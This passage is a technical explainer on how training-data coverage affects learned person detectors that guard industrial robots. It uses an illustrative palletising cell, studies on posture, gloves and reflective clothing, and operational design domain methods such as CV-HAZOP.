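# Data coverage for learned perception in industrial robotics: representing the conditions of use, and the limits of covering them all

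## Learned detectors in the workplace and what data coverage means

In machine learning, data coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the conditions that a system will meet in use. It has become a safety question in industrial robotics because robots that share floor space with people increasingly depend on learned perception. A perception system uses sensors and software to produce outputs such as "a person is present". In a learned system, the software's behaviour comes from fitting a model to examples, usually camera images, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. If a robot stops in response to such an output, stopping is a safety function, meaning that its failure raises the risk of injury. Learned perception is reliable only in conditions that resemble its training examples, and its test results are weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions that the test images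 lacked. Anyone who builds or assesses such a system therefore has to find out which conditions the data contain.

### A palletising cell

The robot cell in this example is invented, and all its figures are illustrative. An arm lifts cartons from a conveyor and stacks them on pallets. Driverless carts called automated guided vehicles (AGVs) bring empty pallets and take away full ones. Workers walk in to pick up a fallen carton or clear a jam. Ceiling cameras monitor the floor around the arm, and a learned detector has to stop the arm whenever a person comes in, but the arm should keep running when only an AGV does. People come in 20 times an hour, and each occasion counts as one entry.

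The layout is adapted from a real laboratory cell that Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. The cell has a robot arm in the middle and three ceiling cameras that record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may still appear in another's images. The safety function stops the arm for people but not for AGVs. It assumes that the AGVs have their own conventional means of stopping for people, and that a collision between an AGV and the arm is not a safety hazard.

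Conventional safeguards do not have to make this distinction. A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and the machine stops when anything breaks a beam. A laser scanner scans the floor and reacts to any object inside a set zone. Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), issued for a presence sensor, defines the safety function as detecting "persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability". An assessor can check this size criterion with a test piece of known dimensions.

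Light barriers, laser scanners and proximity sensors can cause needless stops. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif built a robot that lifts returned parcels from a pallet for a worker beside it. They call light barriers very reliable, but a robot guarded only by them has to stop when a worker enters, even if the worker is in no danger. Bricher and Müller (2025) write in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* that laser scanners and proximity sensors cannot tell people from other moving objects. If AGVs make 15 trips an hour into the palletising cell and each stop and restart takes 20 seconds, the cell would lose five minutes of every hour to light-curtain stops that protect nobody.

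Firms want to recover those minutes. Susanne Kunschert, managing partner of the safety supplier Pilz, told Krischke in *In the long Run, we also expect Efficiency gains in Safety* that a machine should be able to keep running when a vehicle enters its protected area and slow down or stop when a person does. It could also shorten the stop by returning to normal speed as soon as the person starts to walk away. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project, the arm runs at full speed while people stay in the outermost of three zones, slows when someone reaches the second and stops when someone is in the third. An AGV does not affect the arm's speed. *Discussion of using Machine Learning for Safety Purposes in Human Detection* (2020) already had fewer stoppages as one aim when it tested two learned detectors on people in varied clothing.

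The time a plant gains is less clear. Bricher and Müller measured cycle times up to 15% shorter than with conventional safety technology, using a system that set the robot's speed by its distance from individual parts of the worker's body. The 15% figure is the top of the range and comes from one screwing task with few participants. They state that their system is not a certified or deployable safety system.

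### Training, validation and test data

A typical learned detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a score for how strongly its contents match a class such as "person". If the score for "person" exceeds a threshold, the system reports a person and the robot arm stops. Developers build such a detector using three separate sets of labelled images.

Training data are the examples developers use to fit the model's parameters. Annotators draw a box around every person, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters, often millions of numbers, to bring the model's boxes as close as it can to the drawn ones. Validation data are held out from fitting and used to choose between models and settings, including the threshold. Test data are kept out of all these choices and used for the final evaluation, because a dataset used to choose a model is no longer reliable evidence of how well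 that model performs. A team that tries 20 models and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so that score will overstate the model's performance.

Safety engineers use "validation" differently, to mean confirming that a finished system suits its use. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that ISO 13849-2, a standard for the safety-related controls of machinery, deals with validation in this sense. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook on applying the companion standard ISO 13849-1, treats "validation of the safety function" as a step that follows design. The two senses get confused in project meetings, and this can do harm. Good results on validation data do not validate a safety function, because the developers used those images to tune the detector. The term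 "validation data" always has the machine-learning sense, and "validation of the system" always has the engineering one.

### Misses, false alarms and performance levels

A detector can fail to detect a person or object that is present (a miss, or false negative), or it can report a person where there is none (a false alarm, or false positive), for instance by labelling an AGV with a tall load as a worker. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the palletising cell, a false alarm interrupts production for some seconds, while a miss leaves the arm moving with someone beside it.

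ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level covers a range of the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. According to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, level a runs from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁵, b down to 3 × 10⁻⁶, c to 10⁻⁶, d to 10⁻⁷ and e to 10⁻⁸. The required level depends on an assessment of how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Bermuth and colleagues arrived at level b for a slow arm that hits a worker on its normal path, and at level d for an arm that leaves its workspace through a fault. Level d is also the common target for collaborative robots, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026). Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for level b.

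These limits are demanding for a detector. If people entered the palletising cell 20 times an hour and every missed entry counted as a dangerous failure, the detector would have to miss fewer than one entry in two million to meet level b, and fewer than one in 20 million to meet level d.

A performance level also rests on quantities that describe how parts break. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* lists four: the redundancy of the architecture, the mean time until a channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests catch (called "diagnostic coverage", which is unrelated to data coverage), and the resistance to failures with a common cause. A camera and a computer in perfect working order can still miss a crouching worker, and none of these quantities would reflect that. Kurzidem and colleagues address this by treating the hourly limit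 of level b as a limit on their detector's measured miss rate. This is a sensible first step, but it requires justifying the conversion between a rate per image and a rate per hour.

### Why the data act as the specification

An engineer can state the requirement for a light curtain in one sentence, such as "the machine stops if an object thicker than 30 millimetres interrupts the beams." Nobody can write a comparable rule for detecting a person. A rule based on a head above two shoulders misses a worker who bends down to tie a shoe, and one based on two legs misses a worker behind a carton. Each fix runs into another exception, and a rule loose enough to cover them all would also classify automated guided vehicles as people.

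Machine learning avoids the difficulty by doing without the rule. Kurzidem and colleagues see a paradox in this, because machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible, and the result then can't be tested against one. They argue that there is still a specification of a sort, because "the training data represent the specification".

The claim is nearly literal, because the fitting procedure works only on images and labels and has no access to what the engineers meant by "person". If every labelled worker in the palletising data wears a high-visibility vest, the data contain no requirement to detect a visitor in a dark coat, even if the project's documents include one. If one annotator draws a box around a forearm that reaches in from behind a pallet and another leaves such forearms out, the specification contradicts itself, and no reviewer will find the contradiction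 in a requirements document.

Training examples specify the correct answer only for the images they contain. The detector's response to any other image also depends on the model's design and how it was trained, so inspecting the data will not reveal it. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the journal of the German statutory accident insurers, Beckers (2025) points out that very small changes in the surrounding conditions can sometimes have a large effect on an AI system's decision. A sound detector therefore needs a well-chosen dataset, but the dataset does not guarantee that the detector will be sound.

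Assessors used to check the control logic for forgotten cases. With a learned detector, they must check the dataset for missing conditions, so they need a list of the conditions it should contain.

### Coverage, completeness and representativeness

That list is the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. It consists of attributes, each of which is one dimension of the conditions, such as lighting or posture, together with its permitted values. Nobody can define a person exhaustively, but plant staff can specify the lighting, postures and clothing in which people will appear. Kurzidem and colleagues use the ODD in this way, as a substitute for the functional specification and as a basis for measuring coverage.

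Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the conditions of the ODD. It has two parts. Completeness is whether the required values and combinations of attributes occur in the data, and representativeness is whether conditions occur in the proportions expected in use. The table uses invented figures for two attributes of the palletising cell, posture and lighting, with two values each.

| Condition | Expected share of entries | Images in the dataset | Share of the dataset |
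|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good light | 80% | 9,000 | 90% |
| Upright, poor light | 14% | 950 | 9.5% |
| Crouching, good light | 5% | 50 | 0.5% |
| Crouching, poor light | 1% | 0 | 0% |

The dataset is incomplete because it has no examples of the combination in the last row. Checking one attribute at a time would not reveal this, since the data include both postures and both kinds of light. At 20 entries an hour, a 1% share means one such entry every five hours, or more than one per eight-hour shift. The dataset is also unrepresentative in the third row, where crouching people in good light appear at a tenth of their expected share.

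Adding a missing condition to a dataset does not necessarily make its proportions realistic. If the developers added 1,000 staged images of people crouching in poor light, the dataset would be complete over these two attributes, but that condition would make up about 9% of the images against an expected 1% of entries. The developers may want this for training, because a model needs enough examples of a rare condition to learn from. In a test meant to estimate how often the cell will miss someone, however, the wrong proportions would skew the average unless the analyst reweighted the results.

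The detector tested by Kurzidem and colleagues missed 1,897 of 7,532 annotated people, about a quarter. The team had sought out scenes in which detectors struggle, and the test set included people who were partly hidden or covered from head to foot. The result is therefore good evidence that difficult conditions are a problem, but it is not an estimate of the miss rate on an ordinary shift.

### Which learned detectors carry a safety function

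How much data coverage a detector needs depends on what happens when it misses an object. Some detectors are meant to guide the robot's work rather than protect people. If a camera that locates cartons for the gripper overlooks one, the carton stays on the conveyor and somebody fetches it. But a poor grip can also be a safety problem. Bermuth and colleagues count a parcel dropped on a worker's foot among the risks of their robot cell.

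Other detectors warn people, but the required protection does not depend on them. Beckers recommends this role for now. Under GS-BAU-70, a set of principles used by German test bodies, an assistance system formally contributes nothing to the required risk reduction and may only supplement safeguards that would suffice alone. Most of the learned person detectors on sale in 2025 and 2026 whose makers describe a role seem to have this one or a similar one. LUIS advertises a deep-learning camera certified under GS-BAU-70. ifm (2026) sells a camera for mobile machines as "an additional layer of protection" that warns drivers of people and not of every static obstacle. Power Transmission Engineering's *SICK Unveils the Future of Intelligent People Detection* (2025) reports a similar product, also marketed as giving fewer false alarms.

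Learned detectors that carry out the safety function themselves are much rarer. Beckers judged in 2025 that technical and regulatory obstacles still made such use difficult. Kurzidem and colleagues go further, writing that these obstacles prevent deployment in safety-critical environments, which now looks slightly too strong. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor that stops a machine when it detects a person and is certified to SIL 1, the lowest grade on a parallel scale called the safety integrity level. The company itself reports the certification and claims to be first in the world. The certification body of the Danish Technological Institute (DTI) offers to examine this sort of product, and DTI's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* calls the institute one of the few organisations in Europe approved to do so. FORT Robotics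 (2026) promised a demonstration in June of a system that uses cameras mounted in the building, and described it as "safety-certifiable", which does not mean it is already certified.

Conventional sensing has also advanced. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* reports a fenceless guard validated to level d that slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it if "someone or something" comes too close. A plant that only needs to remove its fence may therefore not need a detector that recognises people. The palletising cell does need one, because its arm has to keep working while AGVs enter and leave, and that requirement puts it ahead of common practice in 2026.

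## How missing conditions in the data lead to missed people and objects

The palletising cell's detector will have to find workers in conditions that its training images lack. Because of how developers fit and test detectors, whether it succeeds depends partly on luck. Experiments on posture and gloves support this, but some well-known failures that look like data gaps are harder to explain.

### How a gap in the data becomes a miss

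Training lowers the detector's average error on the training images. If one sorts those images by condition, the average error is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_c p_c\,L_c(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters, $L_c(\theta)$ is the average error on images of condition $c$, and $p_c$ is that condition's share of the training images. The shares come from the dataset, whatever happens in the workplace.

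A condition with no images has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. In the palletising dataset, this applies to people crouching in poor light. Suppose two detectors give the same output on every training image, but one would detect all such workers and the other none. Their training error is the same, so nothing in the training procedure favours the better one. A trained detector may still detect these workers, because images of people crouching in good light and standing in poor light partly constrain its behaviour, but the training data do not determine whether it will.

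A rare condition still counts in the training average, but with a small weight. People crouching in good light make up 0.5% of the palletising images (all figures here are illustrative). For simplicity, the error here is the miss rate. Suppose a change to the parameters would cut misses among crouching people from 50% to 25% but raise misses among upright people from 2% to 2.3%. The improvement for crouching people would lower the average by about 0.13 percentage points, while the extra misses among upright people would raise it by about 0.3, so training would not make the change. In the cell, where 5% of entries are people crouching in good light, the same change would prevent more than four times as many misses as it caused. Large models often have enough capacity to fit both groups, and then there is no trade-off on the training images. With only 50 examples, though, a model may fit those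 images without becoming much better at detecting crouching people in general.

A model can also reach a low training error by relying on the wrong cue. If every worker in the images wears a high-visibility vest, a detector that responds to fluorescent yellow can do as well as one that responds to body shape, but only the one that responds to shape will find a visitor in a dark coat. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that the recording schedule can create such a cue. If a team records all its good examples in bright daytime and all its bad ones at night, the model may not generalise to other combinations, because brightness alone separates the two groups.

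A test set drawn from the same recordings as the training data has the same gaps, so it may not reveal these faults. Suppose the palletising detector misses 2% of upright people, half of those crouching in good light and everyone crouching in poor light. A test set with the same proportions as the training data would give a miss rate of about 2.2%. With the proportions expected in the cell, the rate would be about 5.4%, or roughly one missed entry an hour instead of one every two hours. The test figure is lower because the test set has no people crouching in poor light and too few crouching in good light for their misses to affect the average much.

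Such a miss also tends to persist. A random error, caused for instance by noise in one image, may be gone in the next frame. But a worker who crouches to pick up a carton will still be crouching then, and if the posture caused the miss, the detector will probably miss the worker again. An error that recurs whenever a given condition holds is called systematic. Kurzidem and colleagues trace such errors to wrong assumptions or inadequate data, and they warn that these errors can occur despite a high average score.

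### Removing one posture from the training data

If this account is right, deleting one condition from the training data should ruin a detector's performance in that condition while hardly affecting its overall score. Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) tested this in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* by removing people lying down from the training data. They work on rescue robots, which have to find people on the ground. They recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night, using a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions), a colour camera and a thermal camera.

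They trained ten detectors twice, once on all the training data and once with every person lying down removed, and tested both versions on the same test set. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The table shows results for three of the ten detectors.

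| Detector | Sensors | Overall score, all data | Overall score, no lying people | Lying score, all data | Lying score, no lying people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 53.4 | 49.4 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, colour | 60.5 | 54.8 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| PaintFusion | Lidar, colour, thermal | 65.4 | 62.4 | 18.4 | 0.2 |

All ten detectors ended with a score of 0.3 or less for people lying down. An engineer who saw only the overall scores would have seen a drop of three to six points in these three cases and a slight rise in one of the other seven. The additional sensors did not help. A person on the floor reflects laser light and gives off heat, so the signals were present, but the software no longer turned them into a detection.

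The scores for lying people were already low with all the data, and for three of the ten detectors they were below 4, so those three scores could not fall much further. Kramer and colleagues describe a training subset without any lying instances, which could mean that they dropped whole frames or only the boxes around lying people. If they dropped only the boxes, training would have taught the detectors to treat lying people as background, which is harsher than leaving those people out of the training images.

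Kramer and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training set matters more than the choice of detector. Their results support this for lying people, but not for the overall score. With all the data, the overall score ranged from 32.6 to 65.4 across the ten detectors, a far larger difference than removing some of the data made to any one detector's score.

### Occlusion, unusual poses and unexpected appearance

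In a factory, the conditions that training data lack are usually less clear-cut than a deleted category. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the safety-critical failures in their laboratory cell into three groups:

- **Occlusion.** Something hides part or all of the person from a camera, such as a box the person is carrying.
- **Unusual poses.** The person is lying, crouching or bending down to tie a shoe. Most datasets for person detection show people walking or standing upright, which biases a detector towards those poses.
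- **Unexpected appearance.** The person wears something that greatly alters their outline or surface, such as a fire protection suit or a uniform. Many training datasets contain little variety in clothing and protective gear.

The groups come from one cell, and the explanations rely on general knowledge of public datasets, so the list is a good starting point for an engineer but probably incomplete.

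Occlusion is only partly a data problem. When a stack of cartons hides a worker completely, no amount of training data will help, because the image contains nothing to detect. Training data matter more when the worker is half hidden, and so does which half is visible. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined detectors trained on street scenes and compared their miss rates for pedestrians with and without particular joints hidden. The miss rate was higher when any joint was hidden, by an average of about 21 percentage points for hips, knees and ankles, 12 for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 5 for the eyes, ears and nose. On a street, the usual cause is a parked car that leaves only the upper body in view. A loaded pallet could also hide a worker's lower body in the palletising cell, although ceiling cameras would be less affected because they look down over low obstacles.

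The bias in public data against unusual poses is well documented. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) cites a figure of about 85% for the share of people who are upright in COCO, a large public image collection that developers use to train and compare many detectors. In Ono's simulated rescue scene, the best conventional detector reached an average precision of 53.8%, against 93.5% for his own method, which recognises clothing by the way fabric reflects light and ignores the wearer's shape. The size of the gap deserves some caution because Ono tested his own method in a scene chosen to suit it.

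Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied a setting closer to industrial work. Their company builds robots for solar construction sites, where crews kneel and bend beneath the panels. They rendered 200 artificial construction scenes and changed only the people, keeping the cameras, lighting and positions the same. YOLO11s, a recent detector, found 54.6% of the people when they stood upright. Its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower when the same figures were given poses extracted from real images, which came from the company's own recordings and an outside construction dataset.

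A crouching person also takes up less of the image, and small objects are harder to detect, so size alone might explain the drop. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues selected 130 people who were clear of one another and of the image edges, and matched the heights of their bounding boxes. The gap fell from 29 points to 18 when they shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and to 25 when they enlarged the posed figures instead. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something other than height. A second detector, OWLv2, showed a smaller gap in the same direction, but its result on the 130 selected people was compatible with no difference.

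This is weaker evidence about training data than the experiment with lying people, because Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the detector's training data. They had fine-tuned it on only 200 images, and it may have been fragile in other ways. Swapping one set of standing figures for another changed the share of figures the detector found by about as much as the change of pose did. This is also worrying for an engineer, since the figures' appearance should not matter that much.

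Agarwal and colleagues also show how a dataset can lose a condition that the cameras did record. Labelling body joints by hand is expensive, so their pipeline estimates them automatically and discards people whose estimates look unreliable. Kneeling and deeply bent people made up only 84 of the 3,762 examples that remained, about 2%. Four separate checks, one of which used only the proportions of the box around each person, suggested that such people were about a quarter to two thirds as likely as others to pass the filter. The exact ratios are uncertain, because the checks can themselves mistake one pose for another and nobody had verified them by hand on the rejected images. Even so, it seems sound advice for a team training a person detector to keep the box around a person whose joints are hard to estimate, since the box may still be good.

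### Gloves, bare hands and workwear

Like fire suits, other workwear can look unfamiliar to a detector. *DICL-Qwen3VL* (2026), a study of automated clothing checks, notes that workwear differs in colour, texture and style between companies, project stages and job roles. A detector that works in one plant may therefore encounter unfamiliar clothes in the next. The effect of unfamiliar appearance on detection has been measured best for hands, which are often the part of a worker closest to the machine.

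An early example comes from gloveboxes, sealed cabinets in which workers handle hazardous materials through gloves fixed to openings in the wall. Sharma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collection of a Human Robot Collaboration Dataset for Cooperative Assembly*, filmed ten people in a glovebox as they stacked wooden blocks and opened a toolbox with the help of a robot arm. The participants wore no gloves in half of the videos. Bare hands should be rare in a real glovebox, but gloves tear, and the robot must still avoid the hand when that happens.

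Three models trained only on gloved hands scored lower on bare ones. Each model labels every pixel as left hand, right hand or background. Their overlap score is the area that the predicted and true hand share, divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match. UNet fell from 0.80 on gloved hands to 0.57 on bare ones, and BiSeNetv2 fell from 0.73 to 0.54. MobileSAM was already poor on gloved hands, at 0.56, and fell to 0.51.

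Sharma and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were, using predictive entropy. For one pixel this is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to label $k$. With three labels, entropy is highest, at about 1.10, when the model gives each of them a third. It is only about 0.11 when the model gives 98% to background and 1% to each hand. One would expect higher entropy on bare hands, because the models had never been trained on them. For UNet and BiSeNetv2 it was slightly lower, and for MobileSAM it hardly changed.

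The authors hypothesise that the models often labelled bare hands as background with high confidence, which would lower the entropy, but they did not test this separately. The differences are also small, at most 0.005 on average for the single models. The comparison is imperfect too, because all the gloved test frames show one participant who was kept out of training, while the bare-hand frames come from the whole group. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who plans to stop a robot whenever its detector is uncertain, because in this study that rule would have given little or no extra protection to the hands that the models handled worst.

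Most datasets contain many bare hands and few gloved ones, although gloves are common in industry. In January 2025, *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data in Human-Robot Interactions* named only one collection of its kind that included gloved hands, the glovebox dataset.

Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, have since measured the effect at a dimension saw, a machine for cutting panels to size. A fixed camera filmed the operator's hands, and the safety function had to recognise when a hand entered the danger zone. They trained a small detector, YOLOv8n, on 6,507 real images. Its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 on the whole test set and 0.74 on the 1,000 test images with gloves. Under a stricter measure that also penalises loosely placed bounding boxes, the scores were 0.62 and 0.31. Since the whole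 test set includes the gloved images, the gap between gloved and bare hands must be wider than these differences.

This training set had 911 images of gloved hands, about 14% of the total, compared with 28% of the test set, but the validation set contained only bare hands. After each pass over the training images, the developers compare the current version with earlier ones on the validation images and keep the best. At the saw, this choice could not take gloved hands into account. Nobody knows how much of the gap this caused, since the study did not repeat the training with gloves in the validation set. Bhardwaj and colleagues also offer a more general reason. Gloves hide the creases, knuckles and fingernails that hand detectors rely on, so a detector trained mainly on bare hands loses its best cues at the machines where gloves are mandatory.

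A much larger training set does not necessarily remove the problem. In *AirGlove*, Cui, Kou and colleagues (2026) tested two hand-tracking models, each trained on more than two million images of bare hands, on people wearing four kinds of sensing glove. These gloves carry electronics or optical markers and look quite different from work gloves. The models' estimates of joint positions were off by 15 to 17 millimetres on average for bare hands, and by 19 to 74 millimetres for gloved hands.

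The gloves that caused difficulty also differed between the two models. A glove with optical markers for motion capture added about 5 millimetres to one model's error and 42 to the other's. An engineer therefore cannot judge by eye which gloves will cause large errors, and a test result for one model may not apply to another. These figures measure errors in locating a hand, not missed hands, but a robot that keeps its distance from a hand also needs to know where the hand is.

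### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

The best-known case of clothing that defeats a detector comes from road vehicles, many of which brake automatically for pedestrians. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports night-time tests of three 2023 models. Each car approached a crossing dummy at 25 miles per hour. The dummy wore black clothes, black trousers with a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The crossing had no lighting, 10 lux, or 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. The table shows the cars' average speed reductions with low beams on.

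| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
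| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which road workers wear because they help drivers quickly recognise a moving person. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one, so the problem is solvable. Clothing and lighting also interact in ways that are hard to predict. More light helped the Mazda a great deal when the dummy wore black but not at all when it wore white, while the Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. A test that varied the clothing at only one light level, and then the light with only one outfit, would have missed some of these effects.

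The tests show that the systems were sensitive to appearance, but they do not establish why. The manufacturers may have trained their systems on too few people in reflective clothing. Bright reflections might also overexpose a camera image, or the fault might lie in the rules that decide when to brake. IIHS says that the cause is unclear, and the study's author suggests that the moving strips probably confounded the sensors.

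A narrow test can hide a weakness. In the institute's standard pedestrian tests, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night-time evaluation, but a test with only that outfit could not have shown how the car would respond to reflective strips.

AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a trade-press summary, describes later tests by AAA, the American motoring association, of four vehicles with a robotic pedestrian in ordinary clothes and in the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance workers. At night, the effect of the high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so such clothing does not reliably help or harm these systems. A plant where everyone wears it should test its detector with the garments its workers wear, under its own lights.

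### Unfamiliar objects and the death in Goseong

The same mechanism applies to objects. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an observation with a probability close to zero under the training data distribution. It distinguishes new objects in a familiar scene from changes that affect the whole image, such as fog or different lighting. Under this definition, whether something is a corner case depends on the dataset, and it stops being one when developers add suitable examples. An earlier classification counted traffic jams as anomalies, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that some commercial driving systems operate only in traffic jams. The definition identifies inputs on which training has placed little constraint, but an engineer cannot tell from it whether the detector will fail on them.

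If a supplier to the palletising cell started wrapping its pallets in reflective film, the detector might mistake the unfamiliar load for a person and stop the arm needlessly, or fail to distinguish a worker from the reflections. Well-documented failures of this kind are hard to find for industrial picking robots, perhaps because a dropped or overlooked carton rarely leads to a published investigation.

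One fatal accident is sometimes taken for such a failure. In November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea, killed a robotics company employee who had come to inspect it. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* carried an early agency report that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes.

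The police soon gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the local investigation department said that the machine was not an advanced robot powered by artificial intelligence and that it moved boxes onto pallets. A second officer rejected the idea that it had confused a human with a box. Its sensors were designed to identify boxes, and security footage indicated that the man had approached holding a box, which probably set off the arm. The police were still investigating possible technical defects and human error.

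According to that account, the system had no learned person detector, so a gap in such a detector's training data could not have been the cause. The sensors seem to have responded to a box, as designed, and the man holding it was in the way of the arm.

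## Describing the working conditions and specifying the data

No standard operational design domain (ODD) exists for industrial sites. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *How to ensure safe operating conditions around robots?*, applications differ too much for that, so each team has to write its own. The ODD then determines which images the team collects, how annotators label them, and how developers divide them into training, validation and test data.

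### The structure of a workplace ODD

Kurzidem and colleagues divided their ODD into three parts, adapting the structure of PAS 1883, a British specification for automated road vehicles. The environment includes airborne particles, illumination and temperature. The moving elements are people, vehicles and the things people carry. The scenery is the production hall, with its layout, its background and the places where something can hide a person or cast a shadow.

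For the limits they drew on existing standards. IEC 60721-1 and IEC 60654-1 cover climate and other environmental conditions, while ISO 7250-1 (body measurements) and ISO/TS 15066 (collaborative robots) cover people's size and speed. None of these deals with machine learning, and none can tell a team what the workers in a particular plant wear or carry. One item from the finished ODD looks like this:

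| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Part of the ODD | Moving element |
| Aspect | Person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking 1,600 mm/s; arms and legs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
| Assumption | The limits apply to all personnel whom the safety function covers |

The assumption matters as much as the limits. A worker who runs to a jammed conveyor at three metres per second is outside this ODD but still on the shop floor. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that the road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions a system may encounter. Designers should bring the ODD as close to those conditions as they can and must make sure nobody uses the system outside it. If the palletising cell's ODD excludes running, the plant has to prevent running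 or protect runners by other means.

Written assumptions also give an assessor something to check. Kurzidem and colleagues, for example, assume that other measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference. In the palletising cell, an assessor could ask what keeps the ceiling cameras from shaking when the arm sets down a heavy carton.

The first version of an ODD will be incomplete. Kurzidem and colleagues expect to extend theirs whenever they find the detector is sensitive to a factor they had dismissed or not known about. They also recommend keeping a library of "triggering conditions", a term from road-vehicle safety for circumstances that can set off a failure, so that later projects start with a longer list.

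### Where the attributes come from

The team can identify most attributes of the palletising cell by watching people work there. A single visit on a weekday morning would show only workers in vests under full lighting. The team should observe every shift and return in another season, because winter coats and low sun through the loading door appear for only part of the year. Maintenance and cleaning need separate visits, since a technician may lie under the conveyor and a cleaner may fill the area with steam. Visitors and contractors wear their own clothes, which may look different from the workers' clothing.

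Accident and near-miss records add conditions that an observer is unlikely to see during a visit. The death in Goseong, for example, would be a reason to list a person who approaches the robot carrying a box. The conveyor's fault log is also useful, since each jam is likely to make somebody bend or crouch.

Another way to find attributes is to ask which parts of an image should matter. Cappi and colleagues sorted the contents of runway images into elements that a human needs for recognition, elements that help but may be absent, and elements that should make no difference. For a person detector, the outline of a body is necessary, a high-visibility vest is helpful, and the colour of the pallets is irrelevant. The vest and the pallet colour should both become attributes, because the detector has to work without the vest and with pallets of a different colour.

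Observation and records mostly reveal conditions that have already occurred. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries, helps a team think of others. Analysts combine each parameter of a system with guide words such as "no", "more" or "part of" and ask what the resulting deviation would mean. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They divided the vision process into seven locations: light sources, the medium that light passes through, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 pairs. At least three authors examined each location, and after a year the team had identified 947 meaningful hazards.

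The table takes four of them from an annotated copy, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, and adds an invented equivalent for the palletising cell.

| Guide word and parameter | Hazard in the checklist | In the palletising cell |
|---|---|---|
| "As well as", number of lights | Mirrors create apparent extra light sources | Reflective film on a pallet mirrors the ceiling lamps |
| "Part of", number of lights | Some of the expected lighting is missing, so shadows look unusual | A lamp above the conveyor fails |
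| "Part of", spectrum | The scene differs so much from the training scene that the algorithm may miss detections | Electricians fit lamps of another type |
| "Temporal periodic", intensity | Exposure is out of step with the light, so brightness varies between images | The new lamps flicker |

Much of the checklist will not apply to a given task. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), which deals with changes to images, kept 954 of the 1,470 items in its copy. The checklist is also based on how an image forms, so it does not cover site routines such as cleaning times. For regularly spaced lamps, it gives no specific hazard and notes only that the consequences depend on other parameters, so the team must work out the combinations. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the method's success depends greatly on the analysts' ability, and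 that the number of combinations explodes when they go into too much detail.

### Twelve attributes for the palletising cell

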